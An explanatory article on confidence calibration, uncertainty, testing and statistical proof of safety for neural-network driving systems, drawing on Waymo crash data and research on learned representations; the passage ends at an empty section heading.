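# Reliability and confidence calibration of learned representations in autonomous driving and other safety-critical uses

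## What a driving system learns and what its confidence means

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that software drives for some or all of a trip. The software reads cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), identifies what is on the road, and steers and brakes accordingly. Much of the identification is done by neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers tune these parameters on recorded examples until the outputs match known answers, so nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like. Through training, the network learns to encode the scene as a set of numbers, called a learned representation, and it computes its outputs from them. Most such networks also attach a probability to each output, such as 0.9 for "pedestrian", which is called the output's confidence.

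If a driving system's learned representation omits a pedestrian, no later stage that depends on it can brake for them. If the system's confidence is wrong, the car may brake hard for a shadow or fail to slow for a person. It is still an open question how much of a car's safety can rest on the representation and the confidence, and how much has to come from checks outside the network.

### From sensor to trajectory

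Suppose a car is driving down a residential street at 40 km/h. A pedestrian is standing behind the rear corner of a van stopped at the kerb, with only their head and one shoulder visible.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a robotics textbook, divides the software's job into a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. For seeing, each camera supplies a grid of colour values, and the lidar supplies a cloud of points, many on the van and perhaps a dozen on the shoulder. In a typical image network, small filters slide across the pixels and respond to local patterns, and later layers combine those responses over larger and larger regions. Lidar points must first be sorted into cells. Gammelli and colleagues calculate that cutting a volume of 100 by 100 by 10 metres into 10-centimetre cubes gives 100 million cells, most of them empty. Practical designs therefore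 compute only on the occupied cells, or merge each vertical column into one cell and treat the scene as a map from above (the "bird's-eye view"). Image and lidar networks both produce a large array of numbers, called the representation, with one list for each patch of image or road. If the network has picked up the pedestrian at all, the evidence is in the pattern of numbers for that spot beside the van.

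The next stage turns the array into objects. Its output is a list, and each entry has a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. YOLO, a fast detector from 2016 that the textbook takes apart, shows where such a score comes from. It lays a 7-by-7 grid over the image, and the cell that contains an object's centre has to predict that object. Each cell outputs two candidate boxes, each with a number for how surely and how tightly it encloses something, plus one set of probabilities over 20 classes. The final score is the product. A class probability of 0.9 and a box number of 0.6 give 0.54, so the score mixes doubt about what the thing is with doubt about whether it is there and where its edges lie. The design also has a weakness that matters behind a van: with only one set of class probabilities per cell, it cannot label one box "car" and the other "person" if both centres fall in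 the same cell. (Later detectors relaxed this.)

A tracker then links detections from successive frames into one pedestrian with a position and a speed. A forecasting module predicts several possible futures and outputs a second set of confidence numbers, such as 0.7 for staying put and 0.3 for walking into the road. The planner combines the forecasts with the map and the route and outputs a trajectory, a series of timed positions that might, for example, move the car half a metre left and slow it to 25 km/h. A controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking and corrects for differences between planned and measured motion.

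These stages run at different rates, so they do not simply take turns. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for a small drone of about 30 updates a second for detection, 10 for planning and 200 for flight control. At 40 km/h, a car whose planner also ran ten times a second would travel 1.1 metres between plans.

The stages can be separate programs or parts of one network. In a modular system, engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control separately and specify what passes between them, so each part has its own objective and people can inspect the object list when something goes wrong. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) identifies a drawback, which is that errors accumulate across the interfaces. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that the planner may work from a delayed or simplified summary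 that lacks much of the original sensor information. If the detector drops the half-visible shoulder as too doubtful, for example, the planner never receives it. In an end-to-end system, one trained network maps sensor data to a trajectory or to controls, and training adjusts the whole network for the final driving output. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes such systems as simpler, with fewer components, but harder to interpret. Early end-to-end systems went straight from camera to steering angle, while many current ones still compute bird's-eye features and object lists internally. Guan and colleagues count these as end-to-end because training couples the internal structure to the planning goal.

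### Where the confidence number comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax converts the scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The confidence is usually the largest of the $p_k$. Suppose the network has only three classes to choose from:

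| Raw scores (pedestrian, cyclist, post) | After softmax, rounded |
|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| −4, −6, −7 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |

This calculation doesn't take into account how often the network is right. The first two rows agree because only the differences between scores matter, so an input that scores badly for every class can get 0.84 just as easily as one that scores well. This is why Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, describes softmax outputs as relative confidence and denies that they measure true uncertainty. The outputs must also add up to 1.00, so if the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and post, the network divides the full 1.00 among them even when the object is a wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry.

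Training could still make the outputs match true frequencies. It usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for each example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the network's output for the correct class. With unlimited data, the average loss is lowest exactly when the outputs equal the true probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains how real training departs from that ideal. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by stretching the scores. Going from the first row of the table to the third cuts the loss on a true pedestrian from 0.17 to 0.02 without changing any answers. Stretching can raise the loss only on misclassified examples, and hardly any remain in the training set. The network does misclassify some new images, and it now does so with a confidence of 0.98.

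Guo and colleagues observed this in a network they trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network overfitted on the log-likelihood, meaning that the probabilities it assigned to test images got worse.

### Accuracy, calibration, robustness, reliability

People often confuse accuracy, calibration, robustness and reliability. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods by researchers at Bosch, gives the example that objects a network labels "car" at 80% confidence should turn out to be cars 80% of the time. The gap can be measured in several ways. Robustness is how little performance falls when the input or the conditions change. Reliability,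 as engineers apply it to a whole vehicle, is how rarely the system fails over a stated amount of use under stated conditions, measured for instance in collisions per million kilometres on dry city streets.

A program can be accurate and perfectly calibrated but still unsafe to use in a car. For example, if one in ten image patches from a street contains a pedestrian, a program that ignores the image and always outputs "no pedestrian" with 0.9 confidence is right 90% of the time, which exactly matches its confidence. Fog doesn't affect its output either. But the program never detects a pedestrian, so a car that relied on it would hit the first person who stepped in front of it.

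Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a 2016 design, on the same CIFAR-100 photographs. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. A car using the ResNet would label objects correctly more often, but its confidence would be a less reliable guide to when those labels might be wrong. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

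A detector's reliability depends on when its errors occur as well as how often. A detector that is right on 99.9% of frames, at 30 frames a second, gets one frame wrong about every 33 seconds on average. If the wrong frames are scattered, the tracker can follow a pedestrian across each gap. But if sixty of them come in a row, because a van hides most of the pedestrian for two seconds, the tracker may lose the pedestrian altogether, even though the detector's overall accuracy is the same.

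### Missing information and missing experience

Low confidence can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input, and more training data does not remove it. *The Road to Safety* lists its usual sources on the road: sensor noise, distance, rain, fog, snow, and objects that block the view, like the van. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, typically because the training set did not cover enough of the car's operating conditions. More data can reduce it. Manchingal explains the difference with roulette. A player who knows the long-run frequencies still faces aleatoric uncertainty, because nobody can predict a single spin. A player who has to choose between several wheels without knowing how each one works faces epistemic uncertainty as well.

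The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a pedestrian is partly hidden, slowing down helps because more of the pedestrian will be visible a moment later. If the training set lacked a kind of object, engineers have to collect examples of it. But a low confidence score can have both causes at once, since half-hidden pedestrians may also be scarce in the training data. Manchingal cites recent work that casts doubt on whether the two can be cleanly separated in large networks. *The Road to Safety* notes that the definitions are also inconsistent, because some authors call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible but calculate it with formulas whose result depends on the particular model.

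Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. An example is a network trained on sunny suburban streets that has to drive in snow or in a city with different road signs. A related difficulty is the "long tail" of driving. A few situations, such as following a lane or waiting at a light, take up most of the hours on the road. The long tail is the very large number of rare situations, such as a pedestrian carrying a mirror or a mattress sliding across a junction. A fleet may record any one of these once or never, but rare situations of some kind occur regularly.

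A network's capacity is how complex a function it can fit, and the usual rough measure is its number of parameters. More capacity lets a network fit more of the unusual cases in its training data, but does not add new cases to that data.

### Testing against a recording, and testing in a loop

A car's own driving can cause distribution shift. Engineers often train driving networks to copy human drivers, and Gammelli and colleagues describe how errors can then compound. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the line the humans kept, so the camera view differs a little from anything in the recordings and the network's next output is a little worse. This continues until the car is somewhere no human demonstrator went. One remedy in the textbook is to let the network drive, ask an expert what they would have done in each situation it got into, and add those answers to the training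 set.

Whether a test reveals this problem depends on its setup. In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded sensor data, and the tester compares its planned trajectory with the one the human drove. This is inexpensive and repeatable, and it uses real data. But the software's output doesn't change the recording, so its errors cannot compound. The usual score, distance from the human's path, can also fail to distinguish a safer plan from a more dangerous one. If the human passed the van with a gap of 1.5 metres, a plan that runs 40 centimetres further out and one that runs 40 centimetres closer to the pedestrian have the same error. Guan and colleagues conclude that such scores alone give limited evidence of safe driving.

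In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it meets next, usually in a simulator and sometimes on a real road. Errors can compound, and the car can hit the pedestrian. The difficulty is then making the simulation realistic. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for end-to-end systems, notes that people often write the scenarios by hand and that the simulated road users may behave unrealistically. As a compromise, it simulates the car's sensor views but has all other road users follow paths recorded from real traffic. The pedestrian behind the van then moves as a real person once did, but does not react if the car brakes.

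## Why driving may demand more reliability than conversation

A chatbot that invents a book title usually wastes a few minutes of its user's time, but a car whose network fails to encode a pedestrian behind a van may seriously injure that person. This suggests that a driving system has to fail far less often than a conversational language model, and that claim is fairly easy to support. The further claim that the driving system's internal representation has to be sounder needs more care.

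### The "no refresh" argument

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, from August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, vice president of onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, said that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate. This means they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. A chatbot's user can try again, but in the physical world, he said, there is "no click reboot or reload or refresh".

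A driving system's outputs directly move a heavy vehicle, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect unless somebody acts on it. If the system wrongly steers left, its next output has to start from the car's new position. It can often correct the mistake, but correction comes too late if the car has already hit someone.

There is also very little time. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child had minor injuries. If we assume hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, losing that much speed takes 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres, so a planner that runs ten times a second gets about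 seven updates. A chat model can spend a minute on a hard question. (Waymo also said that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal regulators opened an investigation.)

Nobody checks each output of a driverless car before it reaches the brakes and steering. Waymo employs remote staff, but they answer questions that the car sends them, and they can be wrong. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though no crash followed.

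Finally, self-driving cars make so many decisions that even very rare errors recur. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. At an assumed 25 mph and ten decisions a second, they would make about 5.8 billion decisions, so an error that occurred once in a billion decisions would happen about six times a week. Scale alone doesn't set driving apart, since large chat services also answer enormous numbers of messages, but most of those answers go to a reader who can ignore them.

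Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, which is a good reason to work through the numbers. As Axios points out, strict safety standards would favour a company with more than fifteen years of testing over newer rivals that are relying on end-to-end systems.

### The error budget

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the areas where it operates. Its human benchmark is 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, or one per 4.8 million miles. A car averaging 25 mph would need about 190,000 hours to cover that distance, or nearly 22 years of nonstop driving. At ten decisions a second, it would make about 7 billion decisions.

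So if every wrong decision caused a serious injury, a driving system could match human drivers only by getting no more than one decision in 7 billion wrong. In reality hardly any wrong decisions injure anyone. A more useful way to write the budget is

$$\text{serious crashes per mile} = d \times p \times h$$

where $d$ is the number of decisions per mile (1,440 under the assumptions above), $p$ is the probability that a decision is wrong, and $h$ is the probability that a wrong decision leads to a serious crash. To match the human benchmark, $p \times h$ has to be about 1.5 in 10 billion. If one wrong decision in a million ends in a serious crash, the system can afford to be wrong about once in 7,000 decisions. If one in a hundred does, it can afford only one wrong decision in about 70 million.

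The value of $h$ depends on the kind of error. Placing a parked car 10 centimetres too far away for a tenth of a second is almost always harmless, but failing to detect a pedestrian for two seconds often isn't. The rate of ten decisions a second is also arbitrary, and at thirty a second the 7 billion would become 21 billion. The figure therefore shows how much people drive between serious crashes, and isn't a specification for a network.

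The same caution applies to comparisons with language models. Their error rates vary enormously with the questions, so one wrong answer in a thousand is only an illustrative figure. It looks seven million times worse than one wrong decision in 7 billion, but the two numbers measure different things. An error rate per answer counts mistakes before anybody has had a chance to correct them, whereas crashes are what remain after later frames have corrected some mistakes, other drivers have braked, and luck has prevented some collisions. Testers often choose questions because they are hard, while most miles are easy. Successive driving decisions are nearly identical, so 7 billion of them provide far fewer than 7 billion separate chances to go wrong. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which a truck hits a robotaxi waiting at a light. A like-for-like comparison would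 need a common unit, such as serious injuries per hour of use.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) made a well-known version of the argument in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, written for the driving-technology company Mobileye, but this mismatch weakens it. They wrote that even the most advanced language models made embarrassing mistakes "quite often". They expected a single end-to-end network to reach perhaps a few hours between failures, orders of magnitude short of what deployment requires, with each tenfold improvement harder than the last. They gave no measured error rate for language models, Mobileye competes with the approach they criticised, and the models of 2023 are long out of date. A few hours between failures of any kind also cannot be compared directly with 190,000 hours between serious injuries. Their point about rare situations still holds,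 because a system can drive well for several hours, longer than most demonstrations, without meeting the situations that account for most of its risk.

### Aviation and medicine

Aviation shows how strict a reliability target can be when errors have physical consequences and cannot be retried. For large airliners, American and European certification guidance limits the average probability of any catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion per flight hour. Such a failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. The limit is about 5,000 times lower than the hourly rate of serious-injury crashes in the human benchmark.

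These figures aren't directly comparable either. Losing an airliner can kill hundreds of people, while most serious road crashes injure far fewer. The aviation target also applies to each failure condition separately, and it covers faults in the aircraft's systems but not most pilot errors. A system can meet the target even if its individual parts fail more often than once in a billion hours, because parts can back each other up. Two units that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided that their failures are independent.

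In breast screening, software can mark suspicious areas on an X-ray image, but a radiologist looks at the same image and decides whether to call the patient back. A mistake by the software does harm mainly when the radiologist goes along with it, and there is usually time for a second reader or another scan. The software can therefore be useful even with an error rate far too high for steering a car.

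The benefit of human review depends on how well the person reviews. Drivers of partially automated cars are supposed to check the software continuously, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that monotonous supervision wears down people's attention and that many drivers trust such systems too much. A radiologist with a long queue of mostly normal images faces some of the same problems.

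### Where the argument weakens

The error budget is calculated as if each decision were isolated, but another frame arrives a fraction of a second later. Suppose a detector misses a visible pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, and the tracker loses them only after five misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in a given five frames in a row would be $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion, so even a fairly mediocre detector would be part of a very reliable system.

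Now suppose that 99% of misses are random flickers and the other 1% come from something that lasts through all five frames, such as low sun in the lens or a kind of clothing missing from the training set. The chance of losing the pedestrian is then about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. That is a million times higher than if every miss were random, and almost all of the risk comes from the 1% of misses that persist. So a system can be far more reliable than its components, but only against errors that don't persist.

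The contrast with language models is also less sharp than when they only produced text for people to read. A model with access to tools can run commands on a computer, send emails or move money. If it deletes the only copy of a database or pays a fraudster, asking again won't undo the mistake, and it may take many such actions without anyone reviewing them. Engineers can limit the damage with backups, restricted permissions and confirmation prompts, which have few equivalents for a car already at a junction. Even so, a model that acts unsupervised needs a level of reliability closer to a car's than to a chatbot's.

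How errors combine across repeated frames matters most for learned representations, because many of the errors that persist start in the representation. If a network encodes a person crouching under a grey blanket in the same way as a heap of rubbish bags, it can't tell them apart in any frame, however quickly the frames arrive. There is therefore good reason to require that a driving system's representation rarely lose a road user for long, which matters more than its average accuracy over frames.

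Greater reliability does not require the representation to be richer than a language model's, or every number in it to be correct. A car doesn't need most of what a language model encodes, and it can tolerate a good deal of error about buildings and parked cars. Even a perfect representation of the surroundings would not be enough for safe driving. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic. The planner received the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so perception errors could not explain its crashes. It still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the paper's comparison rate for human drivers. The test covered only one planner in one simulator, so it provides little evidence about commercial robotaxis.

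The requirement for a very low failure rate thus applies to the vehicle as a whole. How reliable the representation must be depends on how many of its errors the rest of the vehicle can catch.

### What it takes to prove a low rate

A low failure rate is hard to demonstrate, because it means that failures hardly ever happen during testing. Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of a serious failure in every mile, and that the miles are independent. The probability of getting through one mile without a failure is $1-p$, and through $n$ miles it is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. We can then ask how large $p$ would have to be for a clean record over $n$ miles to have only a 5% chance:

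$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three and say that the rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. ("Confidence" here means how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that a network attaches to its output.) For example, 3 million miles without a serious crash put the rate below about one per million miles.

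*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the exact version of this formula to American roads, where crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

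The number of miles a car must drive without a failure depends on the confidence level required and the type of failure. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence when it tests components. For deaths, the formula gives about 64 million miles at that level and about 420 million at 99%. Reported injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough at 95% confidence.

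A real fleet will eventually have failures, and estimating its failure rate then takes much longer. With $x$ observed deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate, so getting it down to 20% takes 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and called for other methods.

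The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles to test a robocar* disputes a common reading of the study, that nobody can test a robotaxi properly. It points out that the largest mileage totals apply to cars only slightly safer than human drivers. A car ten times safer than people needs far fewer miles, although the post also expresses doubt that the first cars will be that good. Arithmetic supports the claim about safer cars. If a fleet has had one death, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of deaths is 4.7, so the fleet needs about 435 million miles to show that it beats the human rate. A fleet ten times safer than people would expect only half a death in that distance.

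The human rate has also varied. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, without improvement. If these figures are treated as deaths per mile, showing that an autonomous vehicle matches human drivers would take between 272 million miles without a death at the lower rate and 214 million at the higher rate.

By the rule of three, showing through flight testing alone that an aircraft meets the aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. No manufacturer can fly that much before certification, so engineers have to argue from the failure rates of parts and from how the parts back each other up.

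### Waymo's record

Waymo's latest release runs through the end of June 2026, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is about the distance in RAND's example. The crash rates below are per million miles and count crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
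| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. If the expected count is exactly 58, a 95% interval around 3 crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Even 85% would be a large improvement. The figure for crashes with any injury is based on more data, about 180 Waymo crashes, but it depends on a correction for the injury crashes that people never report to the police, an estimated 32% of the total. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

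Waymo's figures cannot show whether its cars cause or prevent deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In San Francisco, a collision involving at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. The newspaper dates the crash only to January, and a tracker by Humanoid Liability dates the first fatal collision involving a driverless car to January 2025. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in Dallas, and FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that another car had hit him first and pushed him into the Waymo's path.

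The Dallas crash falls outside the dates and cities in Waymo's figures. If the other two are the only fatal crashes in the period, the rate is 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.7. The human rate lies well inside that interval. Waymo considers its mileage too small to draw a conclusion about deaths and does not report them separately.

One more serious-injury crash would lower the serious-injury figure from 95% to 93%, because it would be a fourth event against the same 58. In July 2026, just after the period the data cover, a crash in Los Angeles left a woman in critical condition. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car had struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo.

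#### Limits of the comparison

The human benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven few miles on them, and it has since stopped freeway trips because of problems with closed lanes, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which matters because the human rate of serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

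The software also keeps changing. The rule of three assumes one fixed failure rate, but Waymo pools data from all its releases since the service began, so the pooled figure may overstate or understate the risk of the version now on the road. Updates don't always work as intended. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, for instance, reports that regulators are checking whether a recall fixed that problem.

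Waymo also writes the analysis. Kris Kusano, who oversees its safety data research, is the lead author of several papers behind the method, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. That paper, which passed peer review in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles, found no crash type in which Waymo had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers. The company publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation, and federal rules require it to report crashes, but sceptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies have an incentive to under-report or misclassify incidents.

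The best independent check so far reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed written reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the crashes with the automation engaged met that standard. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. If anything, the method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because people fail to report about half of their crashes.

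IIHS is much less satisfied with the data. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors. Teoh and colleagues read every crash report, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's, but they can't show how often crashes happen.

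Changes in the reporting rules can also make crash trends misleading. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be real, but a 2025 amendment also raised the threshold for reporting. Before the amendment, according to IIHS, scraping a car's underside while entering a parking lot counted as a crash.

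Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at UC Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the vehicles are likely "quite safer" than human drivers in most conditions, but only where they are allowed to operate today. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco said no one can yet say the same of the industry as a whole.

#### Proof after deployment

Waymo's fleet is now large enough that part of RAND's pessimism no longer applies. At 4 million miles a week, it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, compared with 12.5 years for the hundred cars in RAND's estimate. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious injury would be enough to show that a new software release beats the human benchmark for such injuries, and the fleet drives that far in less than four weeks.

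But these miles are driven on public streets, mostly as part of a passenger service. If a new release were only as safe as the average human driver, it would have about three serious crashes in those four weeks, before anyone could be sure how safe it was. A company therefore needs other evidence before it releases the software. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies first, because it considers no single metric enough. After release, the company uses the crash record to check its predictions.

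The crash record also reflects the entire service, including the lidar, the planner, the remote staff and the choice of streets. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead at a 91% lower rate than human-driven cars, but were struck from behind at a rate only 40% lower. A better representation of the road ahead would do little to prevent other drivers from hitting a stationary robotaxi from behind.

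## Whether good performance shows a sound internal representation

A crash record reflects the whole service, so engineers have to test the network separately to learn how sound its representation is. Even then, a network can pass every test using a method that fails in other conditions.

### Same answers, different workings

Suppose two programs calculate a car's braking distance at a constant deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Program A uses the formula $v^2/(2 \times 7)$, with the speed $v$ in metres per second. Program B looks up the distance in a table with one entry for each whole speed from 1 to 50 km/h, and uses the nearest entry for any other speed. If engineers test both programs at every whole speed from 1 to 50 km/h, they get identical answers. At 70 km/h, program A gives 27 metres, while program B gives 13.8 metres, its entry for 50 km/h.

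More tests at the same fifty speeds would never reveal the problem, because the table is correct there. The two programs can disagree only on untested inputs. Program A is also easier to change. If the car could manage only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, an engineer would have to change one number in program A but all fifty entries in program B.

A neural network can end up like a program that calculates its answers with a formula or like one that looks them up in a table. The usual training loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so it is the same for a formula and a table that fit those examples equally well.

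A network can get nearly all its training problems right long before it can solve new ones. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on division modulo 97, in which numbers start again at 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In one run it got at least 99% of these right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps. After about 79,000 steps it could solve those too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", and accuracy on the training problems alone would not have revealed it.

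In this case a test on held-out problems exposed the memorising, and engineers also evaluate driving networks on held-out recordings. But those recordings often come from the same cities, seasons and sensors as the training data. Testing on them will reveal whether a network has memorised individual scenes, but not whether it relies on a shortcut that works across all the recordings. For example, a network that found cars by the dark shadow underneath them could pass every test recorded in sunshine.

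### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) dispute the common assumption that good representations develop by themselves as networks get more data and computing power. They call this assumption representational optimism, and their main evidence against it is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

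Each network takes the position of one pixel (its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. These networks are unusually easy to inspect because researchers can also draw each internal unit's response to every pixel as a picture.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site made random changes to the underlying networks to produce the next generation. The site set no target. In the skull's ancestry, symmetrical patterns appeared first, then a rough face, and later a skull.

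To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved one into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights (the adjustable strengths of its connections) with random ones. They trained it to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The skull it produces looks identical to the evolved network's.

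The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has 12 layers of irregular patches before its output, and the two halves of the picture match only at the very end.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink, and the picture is still recognisably a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight smears or breaks up the picture and almost always destroys its symmetry. The paper shows only selected examples, but they say they tried to present both networks at their best, and they published all the other examples.

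They call what they found in the trained network a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, such as each side of the skull separately. "Entangled" means that features that should vary independently affect each other, so that no weight controls the mouth alone. The opposite is a unified factored representation. Program B's table is fractured because it contains the same law of physics fifty times. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed target tends to produce such representations, possibly in large models as well.

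Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network encodes symmetry in combinations of units, which would not be visible in any single unit. They looked for the combinations along which the activity varies most, and they changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways. They report the same pattern for two other Picbreeder images and for a more common type of unit.

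Training toward a fixed target may contribute more to poor internal representations than gradient descent does. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, who gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm finished pictures as fixed targets. The algorithm produced networks with far more units and connections than the networks that had originally generated those pictures.

The skull paper calls its task a toy domain and doesn't claim that evolution is a better way to train networks. Each network learned only one picture, and the paper acknowledges that a network trained on very many skulls might learn to encode symmetry properly.

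The experiment is also only indirect evidence about how a finished driving network would behave in an unfamiliar street. The two networks give practically the same colour at every pixel, so the picture contains no unfamiliar input on which the trained one fails. The experiment shows that the trained network's internals are a poor starting point for changes, but not that the network makes more mistakes as it stands. Ease of change still has some value to developers of self-driving cars, because they keep retraining their networks.

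### Larger models and better data

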